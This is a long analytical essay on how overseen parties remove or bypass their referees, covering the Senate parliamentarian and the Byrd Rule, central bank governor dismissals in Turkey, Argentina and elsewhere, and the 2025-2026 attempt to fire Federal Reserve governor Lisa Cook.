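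The Byrd Rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, prevents a majority party from passing everything through reconciliation by excluding "extraneous" provisions from reconciliation bills. A provision is extraneous if, for instance, it has no effect on spending or revenue, if its budget effect is "merely incidental" to its policy effect, or if it adds to deficits after the years that the budget plan covers. Any senator can object to such a provision. If the presiding officer agrees, the provision drops out of the bill unless 60 senators vote to keep it.

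Few disputes get that far. Staff from both parties first argue over the draft in front of the parliamentarian, in private sessions known as the "Byrd bath". The majority then rewrites or deletes whatever she advises against.

The 1974 budget law gives the presiding officer unusual power by requiring 60 votes to overturn a ruling on a budget objection. If the presiding officer follows the parliamentarian's advice and strikes a provision, the majority needs 60 votes to restore it. If the presiding officer ignores her advice and lets the provision stand, opponents need 60 votes to remove it. A cooperative vice president could therefore keep a disputed provision in a bill with the backing of only 41 senators, although the bill as a whole would still need a majority. Roll Call's *Partisan blame game falls on the Senate parliamentarian … again* notes that the majority can use this option whenever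 it wants.

### One ruling from draft to law

In June 2025 Senate Republicans were rushing to finish Trump's tax and spending bill, which would extend $3.8 trillion in tax breaks and offset part of the cost by cutting spending on health care and food stamps. One of the larger savings came from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nearly every state taxes hospitals and uses the money to draw larger federal reimbursements. The Senate draft would have lowered the tax that many states could charge.

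MacDonough advised on 26 June that this provision broke the Byrd Rule. Mascaro (2025) reported in *Top Senate rulemaker tells GOP that some Medicaid spending cuts* that some Republicans wanted to challenge or fire her. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama wanted her fired "ASAP", according to Associated Press' *Meet the Senate parliamentarian, the official tying Republicans in knots* (2025). The leadership refused. Keeping the provision as it stood would have taken 60 votes, and Republicans had 53 seats. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota saw no appetite for a challenge. "It's the institutional integrity," he said. "Even if I'm convinced 100% she's wrong."

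The leaders followed the parliamentarian's advice and rewrote the provision so that the limits on state taxes would begin to tighten in 2028 instead of 2027. This still gave the majority most of what it wanted, and the bill passed with the new version on 1 July by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie.

### Changes of parliamentarian since 1981

| Year | Outgoing | Incoming | How it happened |
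|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Murray Zweben | Robert Dove | Removal, after Republicans won the Senate |
| 1987 | Robert Dove | Alan Frumin | Removal, after Democrats won it back |
| 1995 | Alan Frumin | Robert Dove | Removal, after Republicans won it again |
| 2001 | Robert Dove | Alan Frumin | Dismissal by his own party's leaders, in mid-session |
| 2012 | Alan Frumin | Elizabeth MacDonough | Retirement |

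Roll Call attributes much of the alternation between Dove and Frumin to personal working relationships, even though the first three removals look like a party installing its own referee after each election. Both men were also career officials from the same small office.

In early May 2001, Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, had Dove dismissed over his rulings and brought back Frumin. The Senate was split 50-50 between Republicans and Democrats, and Vice President Dick Cheney's vote gave Republicans control. Lott planned to pass President George W. Bush's tax cuts through reconciliation. Dove, whom a Republican leader had restored to the post six years earlier, gave Lott unwelcome advice on how many tax bills could use that process that year. He also advised that a reserve of about $5 billion for natural disasters would need 60 votes.

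Thompson Coburn's *Senate Parliamentarian* (2026), a law firm's short guide to the office, treats Lott's firing of the parliamentarian as the precedent for firing one over reconciliation. The firing was a limited success for Lott. The Senate passed a $1.35 trillion tax cut within weeks, but the cut had to expire after 2010 because the Byrd Rule still applied. The new parliamentarian had also first been appointed by a Democratic leader. A month after the firing, Lott lost his majority when Senator Jim Jeffords of Vermont left the Republican Party for other reasons.

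The Democrats kept Frumin when they took over. Control of the Senate has changed hands six times since Dove left, including that time, and no new majority has replaced the parliamentarian it inherited. Replacing the parliamentarian after an election had been routine, but it became something a leader would have to explain.

### Overrides on nominations

Majorities have been much more willing to overturn the parliamentarian's advice than to remove her. In November 2013 Republicans were blocking President Obama's nominees. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader who had appointed MacDonough the year before, raised a point of order that a simple majority could end debate on any nomination except one to the Supreme Court. The written rule required 60 votes, and the presiding officer followed MacDonough's advice and ruled against Reid. Reid appealed, and the Senate overturned the ruling 52 to 48.

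Republicans extended the change to Supreme Court nominees in April 2017, by the same method and the same margin. Senators call this method the "nuclear option". The vote overrides one ruling and also works as a rule change, because it sets a precedent that later parliamentarians must apply.

MacDonough later described 2013 as "a stinging defeat that I tried not to take personally". The Intercept (2021) objected that nobody had overturned her, because she had made no ruling, and took her wording as a sign that she overestimated her role. The objection is formally correct, but a referee whose advice has just been rejected on the floor enters the next dispute in the same position as one whose ruling was overturned.

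Thompson Coburn's guide dates the last removal or simple-majority override of a parliamentarian to 2001. That is right for removals, but it omits the override votes of 2013 and 2017. Both times, the majority was evidently willing to accept the consequences of an override, and it kept the parliamentarian in place. It wanted a different rule on nominations and could get one without replacing the parliamentarian.

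### Two bypasses in 2025

In 2025 Republicans twice arranged matters so that MacDonough's advice never became a ruling against them.

The first dispute was over vehicle standards. Federal law lets California set stricter ones than the rest of the country if the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver. Under President Joe Biden, the agency had approved several waivers, including one for California's plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. Republicans wanted to revoke them under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel recent agency rules without a filibuster. GAO concluded that the waivers were not "rules" under the Act, and MacDonough reportedly agreed.

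If a senator had raised the point in the usual way, the presiding officer would have been expected to follow the parliamentarian's advice, and Republicans would have had to overturn the ruling. Instead, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had the presiding officer put the question to the whole Senate. Republicans won that vote by 51 to 46 on 21 May and began revoking the waivers the next day. Thune could then say that his dispute was with GAO and that nobody had overruled the parliamentarian. Democrats regarded this as the nuclear option under another name. They had a point, because her view was already known and the manoeuvre served to avoid a ruling based on it.

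The second dispute, a month later, was about how to measure the cost of extending Trump's first-term tax cuts, which were due to expire at the end of 2025. Compared with existing law, extending them would cost trillions of dollars, and making them permanent would break the Byrd Rule by adding to deficits after the period that the budget covered. Using existing policy as the baseline, which assumed that the cuts would continue, would lower the measured cost to almost nothing and allow the cuts to be permanent.

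Republicans argued that the budget law leaves such estimates to the chair of the Budget Committee, Lindsey Graham, so MacDonough had nothing to decide. Graham chose the second baseline. Democrats challenged him on the floor on 30 June, and the Senate backed him 53 to 47. Republicans were rewriting the Medicaid provision to satisfy MacDonough that same week, but they did not defer to her on the baseline, on which the whole bill depended.

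### The ballroom and the voting bill

In May 2026 Republicans were preparing another reconciliation bill, with about $72 billion for immigration enforcement. On 14 May MacDonough advised that several provisions broke the Byrd Rule, and Roll Call (2026) expected Republicans to rewrite or remove them. A Democratic statement from the Senate Budget Committee, *Senate Parliamentarian Advises Byrd Rule Violations*, called the advice "a win for the rule of law".

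Two days later she advised against $1 billion in security funding for the White House. About $220 million of it was for the ballroom that Trump was building in place of the East Wing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republicans brush off Trump demand to oust nonpartisan Senate rulekeeper* (2026). Trump first complained to Thune privately and, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, urged him to fire her. On 20 May he made the demand publicly, writing that she had been "brutal to Republicans" and blaming Obama for her appointment. Johansen (2026) pointed out in *Trump demands Senate Republicans fire parliamentarian over ballroom* that Obama had no say in it. Trump also warned Republican senators that they could be "looking for a job much sooner than you thought possible" (quoted in The UnPopulist's *Trump Demands Republicans Fire the Senate Parliamentarian After She Blocked His Ballroom*).

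Trump had dismissed inspectors general by email the year before, but the parliamentarian works for the Senate, so he needed Thune to act. Senior Republicans declined to support Trump. Susan Collins said MacDonough applied the rules fairly. Chuck Grassley recalled that she had ruled against major Democratic priorities when Biden was president, including a higher minimum wage and immigration reform.

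In early June MacDonough advised that the SAVE America Act, which would require proof of citizenship to register to vote, didn't belong in a reconciliation bill either. Trump renewed his demand on 8 June, writing that Thune should "immediately fire the Parliamentarian". Thune defended her the same day, saying "We lose a few, we win a few" and that the Senate needed "a fair referee". Her predecessor, Alan Frumin, also defended her that week in a national radio interview, *Former Senate Parliamentarian Alan Frumin defends his successor, Elizabeth MacDonough* (Nadworny and Parker, 2026).

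Trump then pressed the senators themselves, telling them at a meeting on 24 June to find a way to pass the voting bill. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana thought they should keep revising the text until MacDonough accepted it, according to Bolton's *Senate GOP scrambling for a strategy to please Trump* (2026). Axios' *Inside Trump's Senate playbook* (2026) describes how the White House sent its chief of staff and two other senior officials in late July to argue for a third reconciliation bill containing parts of the Act. The Senate held an overnight session in August but did not pass the bill, and Scripps News' *Trump push fails to deliver Senate vote on SAVE America Act* (2026) reported that the fight would resume in September. On 19 August, ten weeks after the June demand, MacDonough was still in office and still refusing to accept the Act as drafted.

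Democrats gained nine seats in the November elections and will hold the power to dismiss the parliamentarian from January 2027, when they will have 56 seats and Chuck Schumer as their leader. On 18 November Thune called it an "open question" whether Republicans had the votes to pass a party-line defence package before January (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question"*, 2026). *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that by 3 December he was moving towards a year-end package with Democratic support. A bill that can win 60 votes does not need reconciliation, so it does not need the parliamentarian's approval under the Byrd Rule.

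### Why Thune refused

One explanation is that every majority expects to be in the minority again. Thompson Coburn's guide mentions senators who worry that the other party would use the precedent against them. If Republicans fired the parliamentarian for inconvenient rulings, Democrats could do the same and pass their own programme through reconciliation.

The logic can be written as a small inequality. Suppose that firing the parliamentarian would gain the majority g now, and that a compliant parliamentarian working for its opponents would later cost it L. Let q be the amount by which the firing raises the chance that the opponents install one. The majority holds back if

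q × L > g.

The important term is q, which is zero if a party believes that its opponents will break the norm anyway. The size of the future loss then makes no difference. Just the News' *Democrats may have accidentally triggered Republicans to abolish filibuster* applied this reasoning to the filibuster in November 2026. Democrats were refusing to say whether they would keep it, which gave the outgoing Republicans a reason to abolish it first. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) found the incoming majority divided on the question.

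Fear of ending up in the minority can't be the whole explanation, though. It should have been strongest in 2001, when a single death or defection could have cost Republicans the Senate, yet Lott fired Dove that year. Reid's 2013 override also fits the explanation poorly, since Democrats lost the Senate at the next election and Republicans later used a similar vote to put three justices on the Supreme Court.

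James Wallner, a former Senate staffer, told Roll Call that senators use the parliamentarian as a "scapegoat" for things they don't want to do. He said of the White House money, "In reality, they just don't want to vote for the ballroom." The Washington Examiner also reported that the ballroom money lacked enough support among ordinary Republican senators. The Medicaid ruling, too, went against a provision that several Republicans already opposed because they feared it would close rural hospitals. Similarly, after MacDonough advised against a $15 minimum wage in 2021, Bernie Sanders forced a vote on restoring it, and eight members of the Democratic caucus voted no.

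In Fox Business' *Thune pushes back on Trump's call to fire Senate parliamentarian*, Thune said "You win some you lose some with a parliamentarian" and gave an example of a useful refusal. If an "anti-weaponization" amendment had needed 51 votes instead of 60, he said, the Senate would have added it to a bill, and the House might then have rejected the bill.

A third possibility is that firing MacDonough would have achieved nothing. Thune could replace her without a vote, but he still needed about 50 senators to pass whatever her successor allowed, so he could lose three of his 53 Republicans. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, who wanted to abolish the filibuster, said of MacDonough that "she's literally not the problem". Abolition also lacked the votes, Thune said after a meeting with Trump in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Filibuster Push Shifts Some Republicans as Leaders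 Resist* (2025).

The roll calls need not contradict this, because a senator who knows that a bill will fall short of 60 votes can support it at no risk. Dworkin (2026), in *Trump’s Fired Congress Wants One Last Power Grab. Not On Our Watch*, a strongly partisan Democratic newsletter, counts 52 votes for the voting bill in August, which would have been enough under reconciliation. Dworkin also quotes Thune in October on the reconciliation route, which combined the voting rules with money for the war with Iran: "it takes 50 votes, which right now we don't have".

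The last two explanations fit the events of 2025 and 2026 better than the first. Republicans bypassed MacDonough when they strongly wanted something and had the votes, as with California's waivers and the tax baseline. They deferred to her when redrafting was enough to solve the problem, or when their own side was split. This makes her position safer than her legal status suggests, but it gives little protection to a ruling that a united majority wants to escape.

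The parliamentarian's position also depends on who sits in the Senate. Axios' *Thune's next nightmare* (2026) described Thune as one of the few Republicans in Washington who had refused Trump and kept his job. It also noted that three moderates, John Cornyn, Thom Tillis and Bill Cassidy, would be leaving the Senate. A later Republican leader may have fewer colleagues who would object to firing her.

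### The case against an unelected adviser

Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, objected on democratic grounds that the House, which represents a majority of Americans, passes a bill, and then "an unelected bureaucrat" decides that the Senate won't take it up. Progressives made much the same complaint in 2021 about the minimum wage. The parliamentarian works largely in private, and phrases such as "merely incidental" leave much to judgement, so voters who dislike the result have no obvious person to vote against.

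The usual reply is that the parliamentarian only advises. Michael Thorning of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, told Roll Call that senators can ignore her and that he saw no reason to think her partisan. This answers the charge that she has seized power but strengthens the complaint about accountability, because elected senators are making these decisions and letting an employee take the blame. Van Orden ended up close to this view, saying, "It's the fault of the Senate, by and large."

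Some Republicans want to limit the parliamentarian's time in office. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee has complained of "unchecked power over major legislation", and in 2025 Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas introduced a resolution stating that nobody should hold the post for more than one six-year term. The Senate has not acted on it. A single term would remove any temptation to please the leadership in order to be reappointed. But it would also give each majority leader a regular chance to choose a more agreeable adviser, and the resolution would not stop a leader from firing that adviser before the term ended.

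## Central bank governors: how often governments dismiss them

Central bank governors are the only kind of revocable referee for which anyone can calculate how often the overseen party removes them. Nearly every country has a central bank governor, and economists have recorded when governors took and left office since 1970. Inspectors general and the Senate parliamentarian are American offices with a short record of firings.

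Governments let a central bank set interest rates partly to make their own promises of low inflation believable. De Haan and Eijffinger (2016), in *The politics of central bank independence*, review another explanation from political science. Ministers, backbenchers and coalition partners often distrust each other over interest rates, and giving the decision to an outsider keeps it out of their quarrels. William Bernhard found more independent central banks where backbenchers and coalition partners could credibly threaten to withdraw their support for the government. If he is right, some of the people who wanted an independent bank are also well placed to punish a government that interferes with it.

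### Legal scores and turnover rates

Economists measure a central bank's independence by reading the law or by counting how often its governor changes. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, did both. Their legal index covers 72 countries over four decades. It scores each central bank's law on the governor's appointment and dismissal, who sets policy, the bank's objectives and how freely it may lend to the government.

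Davide Romelli's more recent index works in a similar way and was last updated in November 2025, according to QoG's *Central Bank's governor and central bank board reform*, a page in a University of Gothenburg data catalogue. Romelli finds that reforms since 2016 have increased legal independence in 35 cases and reduced it in 7, according to a summary by IMFS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt. Ana Carolina Garriga's index shows the same general trend, but with many reforms that reduced independence.

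The part of Romelli's index that covers the governor and the board is an average of 14 items, listed in QoG's *Central Bank's governor and central bank board*. Only one item concerns how the governor can be dismissed, so a country that abolished all protection against dismissal would lose at most a fourteenth of the available score, about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the dismissal clause matters most, because a government that wants to remove its governor needs only one easy way to do it, and a high average can hide a weakness there.

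An alternative to judging a central bank's independence by the law is to use the turnover rate, the number of changes of governor divided by the number of years. A country that changes governor every four years has a rate of 0.25. Cukierman and colleagues thought this might be a better guide in developing countries, where law and practice can differ widely. Later work supports them on the importance of the rule of law. Klomp and de Haan found that governors generally stayed longer after a reform strengthened the bank's independence, but that such reforms made no difference in politically polarised countries with a weak rule of law.

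Low turnover may only mean that governors give way to the government, as in Lohmann's model, and a governor who does whatever the government wants may keep the job for decades. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik studied 195 governors in 30 European countries between 1945 and 2012 and found that those with party ties to the government were much more likely to stay in office.

### How many leave early

De Haan and Eijffinger counted changes of central bank governor worldwide before and after the 2008 financial crisis. They call an exit irregular if the governor left before the legal term ended. The shares below are calculated from their yearly averages.

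| Region | Exits a year, 1995–2007 | Share before term ended | Exits a year, 2008–2013 | Share before term ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 4.4 | 61% | 4.2 | 31% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 6.6 | 73% | 4.3 | 63% |
| Emerging and developing Asia | 4.2 | 69% | 2.7 | 74% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 4.1 | 54% | 3.8 | 66% |
| World | 24.3 | 66% | 19.8 | 62% |

More than three in five governors who left office did so before their terms ended. That is a surprisingly high figure for officials whose legal terms are supposed to protect them, but it includes governors who resigned for reasons other than a conflict with the government. In November 2026, for example, the head of Paraguay's central bank announced his resignation after a commercial bank, Ueno, got into trouble (Morina 2026, *Paraguay’s central bank chief to resign after Ueno Bank falters*).

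The count also misses some governors whom the government pushed out. Raghuram Rajan left the Reserve Bank of India in 2016 at the end of his three-year term, so his exit counts as regular. But every governor in the previous two decades had received a two-year extension, and Rajan had been under public attack for weeks.

*The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) tries to separate these cases by motive, using news reports on 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. It classes a change as political if, for political reasons, the government forced the governor out or picked the successor. It treats exits over personal scandals as routine.

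The three economists classed 50 of the 132 changes of governor, or 38%, as political. The share was 48% in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies. Governors who left in a political change had served 3.4 years on average, against 6.1 years for the others. Some of these governors completed their terms and only the choice of successor was political, so the 38% is not a dismissal rate. The classification also relies on the economists' judgement and on what journalists knew at the time.

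Political changes of governor were concentrated in a few countries. Eleven of the 28 central banks had none in 25 years, while in four emerging markets at least three-quarters of all changes of governor were political. Bolhuis and colleagues found almost no correlation between a country's legal independence score and its share of political changes. A governor's risk of being replaced for political reasons seems to depend much more on the country than on the central bank's legal independence.

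### What predicts an early exit

The main studies of dismissal come from Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan, who collected data on the terms of governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004. In *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (2007), they estimated that the probability of a country replacing its governor in a given year rose with inflation, elections, political and regime instability, and the share of the governor's term that had already passed.

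The last of these is partly mechanical, because governors usually leave when their terms end. In a second study, *When is a central bank governor replaced?*, Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2010) therefore looked only at exits before the end of the term, and found that instability and elections still mattered. In Ennser-Jedenastik's European data, governors tied to the opposition were at greater risk early in their terms, but the extra risk disappeared before their fourth anniversary in office, apparently because governments that inherit such governors either remove them early or accept them.

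Artha and de Haan found in data on 101 countries that financial crises also increased the risk of dismissal. Keefer and Stasavage found that governors were less likely to leave office within six months of an election if the political system had more checks and balances. Christopher Adolph found that high inflation shortened governors' tenures only under right-wing governments, and high unemployment only under left-wing ones. Governments seem to dismiss governors for failing at what the governing side's supporters care about.

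Populist governments do not seem more likely than others to replace central bank governors early, which is surprising given how often populists attack central banks. In *Populism and central bank independence*, Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan compared about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018 and found that populist governments were no more likely to do so. There are individual cases, however. In lecture slides, De Haan (2025) names Hungary and Turkey as countries where populist governments replaced governors early with political allies. The 60-country study also found that legal independence fell when populism rose within a country, by about 5 or 12 percentage points depending on the index. Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan suggest that governments prefer less visible methods because firing a governor can alarm investors and provoke resistance.

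### Does firing governors cause inflation?

Countries that frequently replace their central bank governors tend to have high inflation. One explanation is that governments fire governors who fight inflation and replace them with people who won't. The other is that inflation rises first and governments fire the governor for it. In that case, high turnover may reflect governors being held responsible for results, which would make it a poor measure of their independence.

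Dreher and colleagues found that inflation raised a governor's chance of losing the job. Once they allowed for this, turnover no longer had a significant effect on inflation. They concluded that the turnover rate is a poor measure of independence.

Vuletin and Zhu found that inflation rose after a governor's removal when the new governor came from the executive branch, but not when the new governor came from elsewhere. The choice of replacement therefore appears to matter more for inflation than the removal itself.

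Bolhuis and colleagues followed countries for two years after a political change of governor and compared them with countries that had had no recent change, adjusting for earlier trends in inflation, growth and the exchange rate. After political changes, short-term interest rates fell, while inflation and economic growth rose. After routine changes, interest rates hardly moved. The estimates are imprecise, and adjustment can't fully rule out that governments act on expectations not yet reflected in the data. But the pattern is what one would expect if governments replace governors to get lower interest rates and then get them.

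The extra growth affects how much a government stands to lose by installing its own governor. The benefit comes within months, often before the next election, while the damage to the government's credibility lasts longer and is less certain. Expectations of inflation several years ahead rose by about one percentage point when the new governor held unorthodox views, such as support for central bank financing of the government. They did not rise when the new governor was orthodox, even if the change was political.

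Professional forecasters expected governors who arrived in a political change to respond less strongly to inflation than routinely appointed ones. When they expected inflation to be one percentage point higher, they expected a routinely appointed governor to set interest rates about 0.73 points higher, compared with about 0.5 points for a governor who arrived in a political change.

### Pressure and friendly appointments

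A government can also pressure a governor without dismissing them. The economist Carola Binder used country reports written for investors to measure how often this happens. SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline* reports that about 10% of the 118 central banks in her sample came under political pressure in an average year in the 2010s, including banks with strong legal independence. Inflation was higher and more persistent where the country reports mentioned pressure. This method misses pressure applied in private, so the true figure is probably higher.

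Gavin and Manger (2022), in *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence*, used more than 9,000 analyst reports to study public conflicts between governments and central banks. They model these conflicts as bargaining, in which a populist government can often get its way without changing the bank's legal status. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, conclude from existing research that governments of all kinds pressure central banks, and that the banks often change their policies in response. This is the best evidence outside economists' models that central banks accommodate governments before they are forced to. Such accommodation would also explain why populists don't fire more governors, since they have little reason to fire one who has already given way.

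Some pressure on governors is more personal. Greek prosecutors brought a case against the wife of Yannis Stournaras, the governor of the Bank of Greece, which many observers saw as an attempt to make him resign. A court acquitted her years later.

The government's other quiet option is to wait for a vacancy and appoint an ally. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025) examined 317 appointments in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They used biographies, press coverage and a survey of 262 economists to score each new governor's independence. Governors did not become more independent of politicians after legal reforms intended to make them so. Where the law gave the bank control over monetary policy, reforms to protect the governor were followed by more political appointments.

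Ioannidou and colleagues describe this as a seesaw. When a reform blocks one way of controlling the bank and the politics stay the same, the government uses another. The effect was weaker in countries that were applying to join the European Union or borrowing from the International Monetary Fund, both of which could object. An outside enforcer seems to have done more than the statute to limit political appointments.

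### Investors as a penalty

Investors can respond to interference faster than voters or courts. They sell the country's currency and bonds, which makes imports and government borrowing more expensive. If they always did so, a government would face a large penalty for overriding the governor, even where the law gave the governor no protection.

Financial markets react little to most appointments. Ioannidou and colleagues measured the reaction over the 11 days around each announcement. An appointee who scored one standard deviation higher on independence, a substantial difference, raised government bond returns by 0.12% and the currency by 0.02%. A government that chooses a loyalist over an independent candidate can probably ignore a loss of that size. The reactions were larger in countries outside the euro with no inflation target, where the governor has more discretion.

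### Turkey, 2019 to 2023

In Turkey, investors reacted much more strongly. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who called himself an enemy of interest rates, believed that high rates cause inflation, while most economists think they reduce it. The presidential system introduced in 2018 let him appoint and dismiss governors by decree, and he changed the governor four times in four years.

| Date | Outgoing governor | Incoming governor | Policy rate at the time | Latest annual inflation | Lira per US dollar |
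|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2019 | Murat Çetinkaya | Murat Uysal | 24% | 15.7% | 5.6 |
| 7 November 2020 | Murat Uysal | Naci Ağbal | 10.25% | 11.9% | 8.5 |
| 20 March 2021 | Naci Ağbal | Şahap Kavcıoğlu | 19% | 15.6% | 7.2 |
| 9 June 2023 | Şahap Kavcıoğlu | Hafize Gaye Erkan | 8.5% | 39.6% | 23.4 |

Çetinkaya had kept the policy rate at 24% since September 2018, even though Erdoğan wanted him to cut it. The lira fell by a few per cent when markets opened after the firing but soon recovered. Uysal cut the rate by 4.25 points at his first meeting, and it reached 8.25% in May 2020. Inflation fell below 10% briefly in autumn 2019, when firing a governor must have seemed to do little economic harm.

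The consequences came in 2020, when the lira lost about 30% of its value against the dollar by early November. Erdoğan then fired Uysal as well. This time the lira rose, because investors expected the new governor to raise interest rates and because the finance minister, Erdoğan's son-in-law, resigned the next day. Investors evidently cared about the policy they expected, and they welcomed a dismissal that they thought would lead to a better one.

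Ağbal did raise rates, to 15% in November and 17% in December. On 18 March 2021 he raised them again, to 19%, more than analysts had expected. Erdoğan fired him two days later, after less than five months in the job. When trading resumed on Monday, the lira fell by as much as 15% before recovering about half of the loss, and share prices fell so sharply that the stock exchange had to suspend trading.

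The new governor, Kavcıoğlu, was a former member of parliament for Erdoğan's party who had criticised high rates in a newspaper column. He kept the rate at 19% until September, then cut it to 14% by December. The lira fell past 18 to the dollar before the government stopped the slide by promising to compensate savers for exchange-rate losses. Official inflation reached 36% at the end of 2021 and peaked at 85.5% in October 2022. Kavcıoğlu kept cutting the rate, to 8.5% by February 2023.

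The lira fell sharply the day after Erdoğan fired Ağbal, and the later rate cuts damaged it far more. Neither the initial fall nor the later damage protected the next governor from removal. People with wages and savings in lira bore much of the cost, while borrowers with fixed-rate loans gained from inflation and the economy grew by more than 11% in 2021. Voters were best able to punish Erdoğan, but they re-elected him in May 2023.

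Erdoğan changed course within two weeks of the election. Kavcıoğlu left the central bank to run the banking regulator, and his successor, Erkan, a former banker in the United States, raised the interest rate from 8.5% to 42.5% by the end of the year. Inflation was still about 65%. Shrinking currency reserves and the need for foreign money had probably made the old policy too hard to sustain, but the change came more than two years after Erdoğan fired Ağbal.

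The Signal (2025), a current affairs magazine, counts five Turkish governors removed in five years and reports that Erdoğan clashed with the country's top court in 2024 over his right to fire them. The fifth is presumably Erkan, who resigned in February 2024 after a newspaper reported that her father had interfered in the bank's work, which the bank denied. Bolhuis and colleagues class her exit as routine because it had nothing to do with interest rates and her deputy took over. The number of firings therefore varies by source, even in the best-known case.

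### Argentina, 2010

Argentina's central bank governor had much better legal protection. The president could dismiss the governor only for misconduct or breach of duty, and only after consulting a committee of Congress, whose advice was not binding.

In December 2009 President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner of Argentina ordered the central bank to hand over about $6.6 billion of its reserves to pay government debts. The bank's governor, Martín Redrado, delayed the transfer. Fernández asked him to resign on 6 January 2010, and when he refused she fired him by emergency decree the next day, without consulting Congress. On 8 January a judge suspended the firing and the transfer, and Redrado went back to work.

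His victory lasted a little over two weeks. An appeals court kept the reserves frozen but did not secure his position, and on 24 January police stopped him from entering the bank. He resigned on 29 January. The government refused to accept his resignation, obtained the committee's advice to dismiss him, and formally did so on 3 February. His term would have ended that September. In March the president issued new decrees and used the reserves to pay the debts.

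Redrado did better in court than the US inspectors general, since a judge put him back in his job within a day. The law also eventually made the president follow the procedure. But the committee could only advise, and once the government had consulted it, nothing in the procedure kept Redrado in office. The legal protection delayed his removal by 27 days and the use of the reserves by a few weeks more.

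### Cases from 2026

In 2026, Bangladesh's newly elected government under Tarique Rahman abruptly dismissed the central bank governor, Ahsan Mansur, who had led the country's economic stabilisation under the previous interim government. Asia Times called the decision at best puzzling and warned that it put fragile investor confidence at risk. Khatun, in *Bangladesh Bank's independence and the politics of transition*, objects to how the government handled the dismissal, announcing it through the media and naming a successor the same day without a structured search for candidates. The timing fits Dreher and colleagues' findings on elections and political upheaval.

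Adam Glapiński, the governor of Poland's central bank, was put in charge by the Law and Justice party, whose leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, is an old friend of his. Because the law protects governors against dismissal, he stayed in office after the party lost control of the government. Thiffault (2026) reports in *Former NBP chief questions Glapiński’s political neutrality* that in October 2026 Glapiński faced a possible referral to a tribunal, which could leave the bank without a leader. His critics and defenders disagree about whether the law is protecting a partisan or working as intended.

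The most closely watched case, that of US Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, was still undecided in November. That month she declined to attend a White House hearing that her side called unfair (Koroes 2026, *Lisa Cook declines to attend ‘unfair’ White House hearing*).

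## The Federal Reserve and the 2026 Supreme Court rulings on removal

No US president had tried to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, until Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook in August 2025. Her lawsuit led to one of two Supreme Court decisions on 29 June 2026 about the president's power over independent agencies. The Court upheld for-cause removal protection at the Fed but struck it down at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), where it dated from 1914.

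### How the law protects a governor

The Fed's board has seven governors, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Their 14-year terms are staggered so that one ends every two years. A president who waited for terms to end would fill two seats in four years and need a second term to reach a majority. But many governors leave early. Cook joined in 2022 to serve the last two years of a term that Janet Yellen left unfinished, and later received a full term that runs to 2038.

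The president can dismiss a governor only "for cause", a phrase the Federal Reserve Act does not define. The Fed also sets its own budget without asking Congress for money, so the White House could not close it by withholding funds, the way it closed the inspectors general's council.

The seven governors set interest rates jointly with five presidents of regional reserve banks, which commercial banks own. Even if a U.S. president had appointed all seven governors, those appointees would hold only a bare majority on the 12-member committee.

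### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes at once as her principal residence, which can get a borrower a lower interest rate. Less than half an hour later Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!" On 25 August he sent her a dismissal letter citing "deceitful and potentially criminal conduct".

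Cook's lawyers have called the mortgage entry an "inadvertent error" and pointed out that she described one of the properties as a vacation home in other documents (Rugaber, 2026, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort*). No court has ruled on the accusation, and the mortgage documents were not in the record that reached the Supreme Court.

Cook sued on 28 August, and on 9 September a district judge ordered the Fed to keep her in office during the case. The judge held that "cause" covers only what a governor does in office, and that the Constitution entitled Cook to notice and a hearing before she was removed. An appeals court refused to suspend the order. The government then asked the Supreme Court to suspend it, and Cook remained a governor during the nine months the Court took to answer.

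### From Powell to Warsh

Trump also demanded lower interest rates from the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, throughout 2025 and talked about firing him. In January 2026 Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had served the Fed with grand jury subpoenas over his testimony to Congress about renovating its headquarters. Powell called this a pretext for pressure over interest rates.

Trump never dismissed Powell, and by 2026 he had little need to, because Powell's term as chair ended that May. Trump chose Kevin Warsh to succeed him. In September, the Fed under Warsh raised its key interest rate even though Trump had called for a cut. Rugaber reports that Trump and some of his advisers blamed the wider committee for forcing the increase. One decision is little evidence of how independent Warsh is, but it does show that appointing a new chair gives a president limited control over rates, because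 the chair has only one of the committee's 12 votes and Cook has another.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The FTC enforces competition and consumer protection law. By statute, the president could dismiss its five commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He wrote that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

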